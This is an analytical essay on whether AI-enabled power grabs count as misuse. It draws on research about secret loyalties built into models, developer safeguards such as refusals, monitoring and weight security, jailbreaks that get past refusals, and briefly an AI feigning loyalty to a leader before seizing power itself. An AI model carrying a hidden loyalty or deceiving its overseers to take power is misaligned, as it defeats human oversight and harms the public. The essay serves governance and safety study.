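# Are AI-Enabled Power Grabs Just Misuse by Powerful Users?

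## AI-enabled power grabs and the safeguards against misuse

An AI-enabled power grab is the use of advanced AI by one person or a small group to gain illegitimate control over a state, or over society more widely. For example, a president might use autonomous weapons against the legislature. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses the term only for seizing control of existing institutions. It treats growing rich enough to bypass those institutions as a separate route to the same result.

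Some people regard an AI-enabled power grab as ordinary misuse by an unusually powerful user. Judging that view requires knowing roughly how a power grab would work and what AI developers already do about misuse.

### Who might do it

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies the most likely perpetrators as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. These incumbents already have authority over powerful AI because of their positions, unlike outsiders such as a criminal with an account or a terrorist with a stolen copy.

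Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many incumbents would want to seize power. They think the most plausible perpetrator starts with modest aims and seeks more power as the opportunity grows, perhaps out of vanity, ideology, or a sincere belief that a catastrophe will follow if someone else seizes power first.

In these power-grab scenarios, AI outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and other work useful for taking over a country. The number of AI workers matters too. One calculation starts from a forecast that the largest AI company will command about $10^{23}$ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. If AI matched people at equal computation, the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers at once.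 This range is very wide and depends heavily on that assumption, but even its low end is more than seven times the 130,000 people who, by 80,000 Hours' count, worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI of this kind would raise the risk of a coup through singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

A singular loyalty is open obedience to one leader. The loyalty of human staff is conditional, but a developer could train an entire AI workforce to follow one person's instructions. For example, an army in a hurry might train robot soldiers to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so that some of them carry out an illegal order. Nobody has to be plotting for this to happen. Leaders have legitimate authority and ordinary reasons to want tools that do as they ask, and correct behaviour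 is hard to specify in advance, such as what a military system should do in a constitutional crisis when a court and a president disagree about what the law is.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. A chief executive could order the company's AI researchers (themselves AI systems) to build this disposition into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until the army bought one. Unlike a backdoor that makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs, a secret loyalty would lead the system to pursue its principal's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for. Davidson and colleagues concede that in April 2025 it would have been very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model, because the training took extensive technical work and the resulting deception was crude.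 They expect it to get easier once AI does the research and few people are left to notice. Detection methods will also improve, and they leave open whether detection or concealment will be ahead.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. A chief executive might demand an unmonitored copy of the company's best model, citing productivity, months before anyone outside the company can use even a restricted version. Unlike singular and secret loyalties, which do most damage once governments and armies rely on AI, exclusive access is dangerous even without that reliance, because its holder could use the AI to plan a conventional coup or hack into military systems. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as costs rise and as AI speeds up AI research, which could carry one project far ahead of its rivals. They also report an opposite trend. In one dataset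 of the costliest models, four groups built those from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty built the later ones. They judge the forces for concentration to be stronger, though reasonable people could disagree with that forecast.

The risk factors also reinforce one another. An executive whose AI researchers are openly obedient can use them to create secret loyalties, and one with exclusive access can hide that work from auditors who have weaker tools.

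### The check that soldiers and officials provide

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out decisions, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Davidson and colleagues point to soldiers who refused orders to assist in coups, and to the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy.

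The next official in line did dismiss the prosecutor, so the check is far from absolute, but the refusals made the order politically damaging and very public. A coup doesn't need the whole army either. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the other forces stayed out of it. Someone still has to persuade those battalions, though, and the attempt can fail or leak.

AI that obeyed a single leader would remove this difficulty. The leader would have no one to win over before seizing power. Afterwards, strikes would lose their force because AI systems could do the strikers' work, and the leader could discard early supporters. Much depends on how developers build the systems. A robot soldier trained to refuse unlawful orders would preserve some of the old check. Davidson and colleagues expect considerable pressure to build such robots, but worry that this pressure will fail in a war or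 an emergency.

### What developers mean by misuse

A working definition of misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a narrower definition, in which the use must also go against the developer's wishes. It gives the example of a hacker who uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself is the adversary, pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

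Shah and colleagues drew these categories to group harms that call for similar countermeasures, so placing a harm in one of them is partly a prediction about which safeguards will work. They say that the categories overlap and leave some things out.

### A stranger asks for help with a cyberattack

Suppose a stranger opens an account with an AI company, hoping to break into an electricity supplier's control network. Shah and colleagues (2025) describe a series of safeguards intended to keep dangerous capabilities away from such a person. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's current policy on severe risks, keeps the same basic scheme and refers readers to the 2025 paper for details.

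Developers run **capability tests** before a stranger can use the model, to measure whether it could give serious help with an attack. Testers may set it multiple-choice questions, have it attempt parts of a real operation, or compare how far people get with and without its help. They should test a version without safeguards and push it about as hard as a motivated attacker would, since a weak test can make a capable model look harmless. If the model still can't give serious help, the developer can argue that it needs no further protection against this kind of misuse. Google sets its threshold for cyberattacks at the point where the model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Models now cross such thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company places at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.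 Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

**Access limits** determine which model the stranger gets. Shah and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which must verify their customers' identities and check them against lists of suspected terrorists. A developer could also ask users to state their intended use and later compare it with what they do. Shah and colleagues also discuss offering the public a model without the dangerous capability and giving vetted users separate access to the full one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a commercial version of this, in which both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, including the stranger, while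 organisations that want Mythos for defensive security or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme.

**Trained refusals** are the first safeguard against openly harmful requests. Late in training, the developer shows the model harmful requests with suitable refusals, or pairs of answers marked to show which is better, until it learns to decline. Users get around this training with "jailbreaks", prompts that disguise the request or draw the model into playing a character without rules. Shah and colleagues warn that the protection can be thin, citing evidence that most of the training's effect lies in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. Developers respond by finding attacks and training the model against them. In image recognition, more than 9,000 papers over a decade have not produced a general solution to similar attacks, so Shah and colleagues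 recommend combining refusals with other defences.

**Monitoring** catches some misuse that refusals miss. The stranger might break the attack into innocent-looking pieces, asking one day how a network protocol works and the next for help with a faulty script. A model that receives only one question at a time has little reason to refuse. A monitor can check the whole conversation, earlier conversations on the same account and, in principle, patterns across many accounts. The kind of monitor that needs the least compute is a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity as it runs. Probes or small models can check all the traffic and pass doubtful cases to a larger model or a human reviewer.

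When a monitor raises an alarm, the developer can end the conversation, instruct the model to decline, or send the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some prompts to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (2026). Attackers often ask the same questions as security engineers, so a monitor strict enough to catch every attacker will also hinder many engineers.

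**Bans** follow if the stranger keeps trying. The developer can restrict or close the account, and can treat attempts to evade monitoring as violations in themselves. Developers pair bans with identity checks partly to stop the same person from returning under another name. Google's current list of safeguards includes both account moderation and user verification.

**Security for model weights** guards against an outsider who tries to steal the model instead of using it through an account. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run it privately. A thief can often remove the refusals with a little further training, and the company's monitoring and bans no longer apply. Shah and colleagues recommend giving staff access only to what they need and only for as long as they need it, routing other software through narrow interfaces, and eventually keeping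 the weights encrypted even while the model runs. For models that cross its cyberattack threshold, Google recommends a security level slightly above the second on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level can include background checks and teams that look for insider threats. Google thinks a higher level is probably unwarranted for these models, because defenders can also use AI and tighter security slows research.

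No single obstacle in the series is reliable. The case for combining them depends on their failing in somewhat different ways, so that a trick that gets past the refusals may still be caught by a monitor. Developers check this by attacking their own systems. Shah and colleagues would give the mock attackers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may try much harder. They also acknowledge that no company can solve the problem alone, since a stranger whom one developer turns away can go to another with weaker protections.

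Safeguards against misuse make sense when the user is a stranger. The developer controls the model the stranger wants to use, so it can ask for identification, read the alerts and close the account. Google requires its deployment safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For internal deployment, meaning use inside the organisation that built the model, it relies on baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise lists protection against misuse under external deployment. But the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most run the company, or the government it answers to, and it is unclear whether the same measures would stop them.

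## The argument that a power grab is misuse, premise by premise

People who hold the misuse view think that the same measures would stop a chief executive or a president too, provided developers made them strong enough. The argument has four premises:

1. In a power grab, a person deliberately uses AI to wrong other people.
2. Deliberate harmful use of AI is misuse, whoever the user is.
3. One set of safeguards can handle all risks of the same kind.
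4. For misuse, that set consists of the existing safeguards, strengthened where necessary.

The first two premises are meant to establish the classification claim, that a power grab is a kind of misuse. There is a small gap between them, because one is about wronging people and the other is about harming them. The argument works if taking away people's say over their government counts as harming them, and most people would probably agree that it does.

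The sufficiency claim, that safeguards designed against misuse are enough to prevent power grabs, needs all four premises. It can be false even if the classification claim is true. Burglary and embezzlement are both theft, for example, but a stronger lock doesn't stop a treasurer who holds the key, so a company worried about embezzlement needs an auditor. The sufficiency claim could also be true if the classification claim is false. A model trained to refuse cyberattacks might refuse to attack a parliament's network whether or not anyone calls the attack misuse.

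Read loosely, premises 3 and 4 are true by definition. Any list of measures that worked would be "one set", and a defender of the argument could describe any new measure as a strengthening of the old ones. For example, an audit that searches a model for secret loyalties would count as better monitoring. The sufficiency claim is informative to developers only if it means that better versions of the measures they already aim at outsiders would be enough, without additions designed for the people in charge.

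### Domination as a "misuse catastrophe"

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give a detailed argument that supports the classification claim. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. They call an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

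If developers fail to align AGI, it might disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal it could have. If they succeed, the people who control it could dominate everyone else, perhaps by taking over covertly or by manipulating a population into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call such domination a "misuse catastrophe". They build on Friederich (2023) and Yum (2024), who also argued that aligned AGI creates severe risks of misuse.

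Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from the group whose goals the AI serves. If a developer aligns AGI to the board of one company, the AGI gives weight to what board members want and none to what anyone else wants. Any member, or a few acting together, can use it for their own benefit, and nothing in its goals limits the harm to people outside the board. Access to technology has always been unequal, but this technology would be powerful enough to suppress the rest of humanity. They add that anyone who thinks a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should accept that a group controlling an aligned one could too.

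The argument depends on the AGI serving a group that leaves someone out. If the AGI served everyone whose interests matter morally, it would have nobody to disregard, so alignment does not by definition lead to misuse. But in practice a broad group may offer little protection, because people with enough access, such as a company's board, could retrain the AGI to serve them instead.

It also matters whether the AI's goals change when its controllers' goals do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI's alignment static if its goals match the group's now but may not later, and dynamic if they continue to match as the group changes its mind. Most seizures of power would take many steps, and dynamic alignment makes such plans much easier to carry out. Some safety researchers aim for a similar property called "corrigibility", which means that people can correct an AI's goals after training, but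 whoever controls a corrigible system can also give it worse goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then divide the people who might misuse AGI into users and designers. Users have to get past the model's protections, for instance with a jailbreak. Designers can change the model itself, by training it further or by altering its internal activity as it runs. Someone who steals the weights is effectively a designer, and a user whom the company allows to fine-tune the model comes close. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard misuse by designers as the most straightforward scenario. They add that a government, corporation or dictator could coerce the designers, so controlling them tightly isn't always reassuring.

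This division fits premise 2, because under it a hacker and an executive both misuse the same technology. But it is a problem for premise 4, because a user has to get around a refusal that a designer can train away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that GPT-4 refused some harmful requests even when its designers made them, but they consider this arrangement unstable because it lasts only while the designers are well-intentioned or someone else keeps them under control.

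Their recommendations don't support the sufficiency claim either. They want better methods for controlling AI systems and models that withstand manipulation, but they emphasize governance most. This could include customer identity checks, an ordinary misuse safeguard, but also mandatory risk assessments by outsiders with extensive access, clearer legal liability, and less racing between developers.

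Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do little in the paper to defend the word "misuse". They "take it that" misuse will usually follow when an AI gives other people's interests no weight, and they call the result a "misuse catastrophe". Someone who rejects premise 2 could accept their whole account of who would dominate whom and still prefer another name.

### Where other works put concentrated power

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) had already made a similar choice in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The paper, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sorts risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race comes from competitive pressure, organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs are a danger that arises within the technology itself. The malicious use category includes censorship and mass surveillance that "irreversibly concentrate power", alongside engineered pandemics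 and propaganda.

Hendrycks and colleagues open their discussion of malicious use with the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people. The attackers were outsiders, but the category isn't limited to outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to increase the destructive capacity of the most powerful people as well as the general population.

Sorting risks by cause supports classifying power grabs as misuse, because a coup is intentional and so has more in common with a terrorist attack than with an industrial accident. But risks with the same cause may need different remedies. For malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers. Biosecurity doesn't address mass surveillance, and restricting access can leave fewer people in control of powerful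 AI. Remedies already differ within the category of malicious use, which counts against premise 3.

Other classifications separate concentrated power from misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also defines misuse as people using AI for deliberate harm, but lists power concentration under "systemic risks", which emerge as AI becomes part of economic and political systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives power concentration its own heading, which covers cases where the technology does exactly what its operators intend.

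A defender of the misuse view can reasonably reply to both that concentration can build up without anyone planning it, whereas a power grab is something a person does. A company might come to own most of the world's computing power through ordinary competition, and its chief executive might later use it to take over a government. On this view, the company's growth is systemic and the takeover is misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the compatible point that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that an account of one must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

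This reply defends the classification claim by narrowing it. If misuse begins only when the executive acts, it excludes the years in which the company gained its advantage. A monitor that looks for harmful requests would find nothing in those years, though they may be the easiest time to intervene.

Even Davidson and colleagues recommend "rules against AI misuse", which is fair evidence that people who take power grabs seriously find the word natural. But it is weak evidence for the sufficiency claim, because in the same sentence they also recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing the most advanced systems among several parties. Elsewhere they list "extreme misuse of AI" among the outcomes that someone might seize power to prevent, so they don't always use "misuse" to mean the power grab itself.

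Public debate offers less support than one might expect. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examines arguments about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately extracted each speaker's chain of reasoning, and a third combined their results. The researchers then compared the reasoning behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions to find where it first diverged.

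In the version revised in September 2026, one group of arguments about existential risk concerns whether the danger is human misuse or AI acting on its own. Eight speakers on the optimistic side argued that AI is a tool without a will, so any danger to civilisation comes from people who misuse it. Seven on the pessimistic side argued that control of powerful AI would become concentrated and make authoritarian rule possible, perhaps permanently.

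Truong and colleagues put both arguments under the same theme, but don't report any speaker describing concentrated power as misuse. The eight optimists mostly argued that people should worry less about AI itself. Worry about concentrated power was common on the podcast, where 101 of 138 conclusions about corporate or state power were pessimistic. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and a split of eight speakers to seven is weak evidence of how widespread either argument is.

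People assume the misuse view more often than they argue for it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that aligned AI could let a few people dominate the rest, and Hendrycks and colleagues classify the concentration of power as malicious use. Neither work defends the further claim that misuse safeguards would be enough, and the best argument for that claim is practical.

### The practical case for a single category

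Suppose a hacker and a general each ask a model to break into the army's command network and take control of it. The requests and the likely damage are the same. If the model should refuse the hacker, it should refuse the general, and a separate category for powerful people might suggest that rank makes a difference. Ordinary language supports calling both cases misuse, since "misuse of public funds" usually describes people who were entitled to handle the money. Google DeepMind's definition requires misuse to go against the developer's wishes, so it fits less well when the person responsible runs the developer.

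Much of the necessary equipment also exists already. Davidson and colleagues make six main recommendations to AI developers, and three of them extend familiar misuse safeguards:

- **Rules.** Model specifications and government contracts should forbid help with coups. AI systems that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security.
- **Testing.** Several independent groups should attack the models to check that they follow these rules.
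- **Information security.** Companies should prevent unauthorised access to versions without safeguards, even by senior executives.

A company could start on all three with its existing teams, although security against its own executives is much more demanding than security against thieves. The other recommendations are audits for secret loyalties, openness about capabilities and the use of computing power, and shared access to the most capable systems. A defender could plausibly treat the audits as an extension of existing model tests. Openness and shared access are harder to describe as extensions of what developers now do to keep strangers out.

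Trained refusals may be the most promising existing safeguard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. Such a system could refuse even its designers, but they would first have to build it, and they have reasons not to. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and incomplete training could leave a system that follows instructions well but is poor at resisting misuse.

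Davidson and colleagues offer another reason why ordinary safeguards might work on powerful people. They accept that a determined leader could remove many of them, but some leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and safeguards could prevent that opportunity from arising. A chief executive who never has an unmonitored copy of the best model may never start to wonder what it could do. This is probably the best argument for premise 4, because it doesn't require safeguards to withstand a leader determined to remove them. It is still a conjecture about motives, and while it fits someone whose ambitions start modest and grow, it offers little protection against someone who already wants to take over.

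Having fewer categories is an advantage. Each new one needs a definition, tests, thresholds and staff, and harms can be missed when two teams each think the other is responsible. But simplicity can't establish premise 3. If categories are meant to group harms that need similar countermeasures, as Google DeepMind's are, then merging two of them makes sense only if their countermeasures are similar. Simplicity is a good reason to merge them when the evidence for and against that similarity is evenly balanced.

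A misuse rule can also spare developers a judgement they are badly placed to make. Power grabs are defined as illegitimate, so a rule against them seems to require a company to decide who is entitled to govern. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be president, and the company has no mandate to choose between them. A misuse rule can focus on the act, so the company can refuse to help either claimant hack voting machines, forge evidence or plant a secret loyalty in the army's software. This works well for acts that are wrong whoever commits them, but less well for policing or surveillance, where the same request may be proper from one government and oppressive from another.

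Finally, the misuse label clearly distinguishes power grabs from misalignment. When a misaligned AI causes harm, the obvious remedy is to make AI do what people want. In a power grab, the AI already does what somebody wants, so the same remedy could make things worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", but they think some influential alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by making AI easier to control. The misuse label is at least a warning not to expect alignment research to prevent power grabs.

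The contrast is less clear in some cases that worry Davidson and colleagues. A chief executive who builds a secret loyalty into military AI gets the behaviour he intended, but to the army that bought the system it looks like AI with hidden aims. Tests designed to find misalignment might be the best way to catch the secret loyalty. In another case, a leader might stage a coup with AI that is only pretending to be loyal. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself.

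## Whether misuse includes acts by people entitled to use the system

Definitions of misuse combine up to three conditions: someone uses an AI system, they intend to cause harm, and the use goes against someone's wishes or rules. A chief executive or president who seizes power with AI clearly meets the first condition. They may not meet the other two, because they may sincerely expect to do good and may also be the person whose wishes or rules apply.

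### When the developer is the culprit

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind include all three conditions, requiring that misuse also go "against the intent of the developer". They count modifying or deploying a system as using it. Suppose the whole leadership of an AI company decides to take over the government with the company's own model. The leaders act deliberately and do great harm, but because they are the developer, their actions don't go against its intent and so aren't misuse under this definition.

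The model isn't misaligned either, because it is doing what the developer asked. The takeover also fits neither of Shah and colleagues' other two risk areas, mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes are harms that the AI didn't know it would cause and the developer didn't want. Structural risks are harms that nobody intends and that a change in one person's behaviour wouldn't have prevented. Their structural risks include the similar danger that AI will stabilise dictatorships, but a plot by a few executives is intentional.

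The gap is consistent with their scheme, since they don't present their areas as exhaustive, and a company can hardly plan its safeguards as if its entire leadership were the threat. But anyone who defends the misuse view using their definition has to give up the claim that every power grab is misuse.

How many power grabs fall into the gap depends on who counts as "the developer". If the developer is the company, with its board and published policies, then a chief executive who plots behind the board's back is acting against the developer's wishes, much as a hacker is. So is a president who buys a model and breaks the supplier's terms. A power grab falls into the gap only when the people who speak for the company approve, either because they are all in the plot or because they knowingly sell a government what it needs for one. The same coup would then stop being misuse once the board voted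 for it. This strange result is a good reason to think that the developer's wishes have little to do with why misuse is wrong. The clause makes more sense as a practical one, since a company can write its wishes into a usage policy and enforce them.

Broader definitions leave the clause out. Shah and colleagues compare their term with "malicious use", which Brundage and colleagues defined in 2018 as deploying or compromising AI to undermine other people's security. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes misuse as applying AI in ways that "violate laws and democratic values". Its examples include phishing, as well as censorship and surveillance, which governments are well placed to carry out. It is unclear whether an act that breaks no law can fit this wording. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) applies the word "misuse" to governments that repurpose AI systems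 they already have.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, misuse means that the user supplies a harmful objective and AI changes what the user can accomplish. A schematic formula expresses the change:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user could do alone, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the AI's capability, and $X$ is any outside access that the user and the AI can draw on together. Nobody has put numbers to these terms, but they are useful for comparing a hacker with a defence minister. Both might have the same model, but the minister starts with far more capability, and $X$ might include military networks, so the same answer from the model could lead to much greater harm. The definition covers both users, but a capability test that measures how much a model helps a novice may be a poor guide to how much it would help the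 minister.

Premise 2, that deliberate harmful use of AI is misuse whoever the user is, therefore holds under the broader definitions, but not under Google DeepMind's when the developer itself is to blame. Excluding those cases is hard to justify except on practical grounds, so the broader definitions seem better for deciding what a power grab is.

### The legitimate-access objection

Identity checks, vetting and security for model weights all separate people who may use a system from people who may not. None of these measures stops incumbents. A chief executive can prove his identity, the company trusts him with its best model, and he has no need to steal the weights. A defence ministry may be the kind of vetted customer for which the company built a less restricted version. More accurate checks wouldn't help, because incumbents are in fact authorised.

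*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research on how companies govern AI they use internally, lists who could carry out an AI-enabled coup: the AI system itself, people with privileged access to it, people with rogue access, or some combination. Checks on authorisation are a sensible response to rogue access but do very little about privileged access. Governments that can't see what a company's internal systems can do may not notice the problem in time.

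Limiting access may even add to the danger, because stricter vetting leaves fewer people with access, and those who run the vetting are always among them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations a model with capabilities that could cause serious harm. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that Anthropic appears to be behaving responsibly, but points out that a private company is deciding by its own criteria whom to trust with a strategically important capability.

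The objection is a serious problem for premise 4, which relies on strengthening existing safeguards, but only for the safeguards that check who the user is. Trained refusals and monitoring respond to what a user asks for, so they could in principle stop an authorised person, although it matters a great deal who controls them. Shah and colleagues also want to limit the number of people who can access model weights without anyone else's agreement. A company that applied this rule to its chief executive would be restricting someone it had already authorised.

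It is much weaker as an argument about what misuse means. Permission to use something is rarely permission to use it for any purpose. A bank clerk may open customers' accounts to serve them, but a clerk who opens them to steal is misusing that access, even with valid credentials.

### Insiders in computer security

Computer security has a large literature on such people, and it often uses the word "misuse" for what they do. Open Risk Manual's *Misuse* takes its definition from VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents. VERIS defines misuse as using "entrusted organizational resources or privileges" for a purpose other than the intended one, and only people the organisation trusts, such as staff and partners, can commit it. VERIS classifies a stranger's break-in as hacking. Under these definitions, the scheming executive is a standard case of misuse, while Google DeepMind's example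 of a hacker attacking infrastructure isn't misuse.

This is good evidence that people with authorised access can still commit misuse. It is also evidence that insiders need separate attention, because security specialists don't rely on intruder defences to stop them. Verizon's *Privilege Misuse*, part of the telecommunications company's regular reporting on data breaches, treats this misuse as a separate pattern. Insiders commit nearly all of it, and Verizon sees different types of culprit working together more often in this pattern than in any other. A later edition recommends controls that limit what people with legitimate access can do, such as disabling dormant accounts and confining administrator powers to dedicated accounts. The research organisation MITRE adds that malicious insiders do more than misuse computers, so a framework for stopping them must also cover physical, organisational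 and human factors.

The two sets of controls overlap. For example, disabling a dormant account also stops an outsider who has bought the password. Shah and colleagues borrow from insider security in their plans for misaligned AI, where they treat the model as an "untrusted insider" and restrict and monitor it. A company could use existing insider-security methods to restrict and monitor its executives too.

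The comparison works less well for people with more power. A dishonest employee wrongs an employer who decides what the computers are for, keeps the logs and can dismiss the employee. A board might fill that role for a chief executive, but a head of government has no employer in the same sense. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which analyses how civilians could lose control of AI-dependent armed forces, distinguishes digital security from coup prevention by what each protects. Both try to stop anyone from gathering the capabilities needed for some forbidden step, but digital security protects a policy about digital resources, while coup prevention protects a constitutional relationship between organisations and citizens. The rules for using an army's network might allow a general to use it against parliament. Digital security doesn't determine what civilians are entitled to command,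 but it is still necessary, because civilians who lose control of the army's computers may be unable to command the army.

### Abuse of office

Corruption is a closer comparison, since the victims include the public. A minister who takes a bribe to award a contract usually has the authority to award it. The offence lies in the reason for the decision, and ministers can commit it only because they hold office.

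The sociologist Edwin Sutherland described this kind of wrong in *White-Collar Criminality* (1940). He argued that the offences of business and professional people consist mainly of a "violation of delegated or implied trust". Many involve a person who holds two conflicting positions and betrays one for the other. He compared this to a football coach refereeing his own team's match. An executive who oversees a model's safety tests while planning to use the model against the government is in much the same position.

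So abuse of office also supports premise 2, but it counts against premise 3, the idea that one set of safeguards can handle all risks of the same kind. Locks and burglary laws wouldn't control ministers, so countries also have specific offences such as bribery, rules about declaring financial interests, and often auditors or anti-corruption investigators with some independence from the people they investigate.

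Even specialised enforcement can miss one party to a corrupt deal. Sutherland observed that political graft nearly always involves collusion between politicians and business people, but that prosecutors generally charged only the politicians. For example, a court convicted Judge Manton of accepting $664,000 in bribes, but nobody prosecuted the six or eight companies that paid them. A power grab could involve a similar deal between a political leader and an AI company, and investigators who could examine only one side might never find it.

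A defender of the misuse view can correctly point out that bribery is still a crime even though specialized anti-corruption police investigate it. By the same reasoning, power grabs can still be classified as misuse. But they would then be a special kind of misuse with its own rules and investigators, which is most of what critics of the misuse view want.

### Is white-collar crime crime?

Sutherland's larger argument started a very similar dispute. Criminologists had concluded from police and prison records that poverty and its effects caused crime, since fewer than two per cent of new prisoners came from the upper class. Sutherland replied that the records left out most of the crimes respectable people committed. In one year, an officer of a grocery chain embezzled $600,000, six times the chain's annual losses from 500 burglaries and robberies.

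Sutherland insisted that these offences were "real crime" and differed mainly in how the law was enforced. Police and criminal courts dealt with the poor, while inspectors and commissions dealt with businessmen, often by telling them to stop. To support this, in *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?* (1945), he counted 547 adverse legal decisions against the seventy largest industrial and mercantile corporations in the United States, under laws on antitrust, false advertising, labour relations, and patents, copyrights and trademarks. Only 49 came from criminal courts. He then applied the two criteria that legal scholars generally used, that the law describes an act as socially injurious and provides a penalty for it, and found that 473 of the decisions concerned crimes.

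*From White Collar Crime to Exploitation* (Pepinsky 1974) summarises the legal scholar Paul Tappan's 1947 objection that researchers should recognise a crime only where a court has convicted someone. This rule has the advantage of stopping sociologists from branding people as criminals on their own authority. Applied to power grabs, however, it would absurdly make only failed coups crimes, because a leader who seized power successfully could choose the judges. Sutherland had already covered such cases in 1940 by counting behaviour as criminal when the offender escapes conviction only by putting pressure on the court.

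Sutherland's side of the dispute is therefore the better model for classification, and it favours the misuse view. He also gave a reason to distrust separate treatment for powerful people. Lawmakers wrote the antitrust laws so that injunctions and civil suits could replace criminal trials, and later laws did the same. Sutherland thought these special procedures concealed the criminality of what companies did and removed the stigma. A separate category for power grabs could have the same effect. If "misuse" leads to a ban and a police report, while "governance concerns" about an executive lead to a meeting, the executive benefits from the distinction.

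But Sutherland's explanation for the leniency, that powerful offenders had influence over the law and its enforcement, also raises a concern about the misuse view. He thought embezzlement was an exception that confirmed his explanation. Laws against it came much earlier than laws protecting investors and consumers, because the embezzler is usually an employee and the victim an employer. AI companies have likewise written detailed safeguards against strangers who might abuse their products, and they have less reason to write equally demanding ones against themselves.

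A shared name doesn't remove that influence. Thirty years after Sutherland called white-collar crime real crime, the US Department of Justice's research institute still complained that it received "scant attention" from law enforcement and researchers, though the institute also saw public awareness growing. The complaint appears in the foreword to Edelhertz's *The Nature, Impact and Prosecution of White-Collar Crime* (1970), a study for the department. One historical case can't show that naming a wrong is useless, but this one suggests that classing executives' acts as misuse wouldn't by itself make anyone check on them.

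Sutherland also treated white-collar crime as a distinct category within crime, defined by the offender's position. His 1949 definition, which Simpson (2019) quotes in *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime*, covers crimes by people "of respectability and high social status" in the course of their work. Simpson thinks the long argument over that definition matters because it affects what researchers can know about the offences.

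Pepinsky pointed out that Sutherland's definition makes even a simple breach of contract a white-collar crime, since a losing defendant usually pays court costs on top of damages. He accepted this result but thought the definition was still too narrow, because it left out injuries that no law forbids, and the law reflects the power of the people who support it. He proposed studying the wider category of "exploitation" instead. But a broad definition is less useful to a developer choosing safeguards. OpenAI's definition of misuse covers both a phishing email and a censorship system, and a developer learns little about how to prevent either from knowing that both are misuse.

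### Three hard cases for intent

Critics also accused Sutherland of dismissing a basic protection, the requirement of criminal intent. *The Sociological Origins of "White-Collar Crime"*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, makes this objection. Sutherland had answered it in 1945 by arguing that many states already convicted people of ordinary offences, including bigamy and passing bad cheques, without requiring proof of intent or without presuming innocence. Premise 1 of the misuse view also raises the question of intent, because it describes a power grab as a person deliberately using AI to wrong others.

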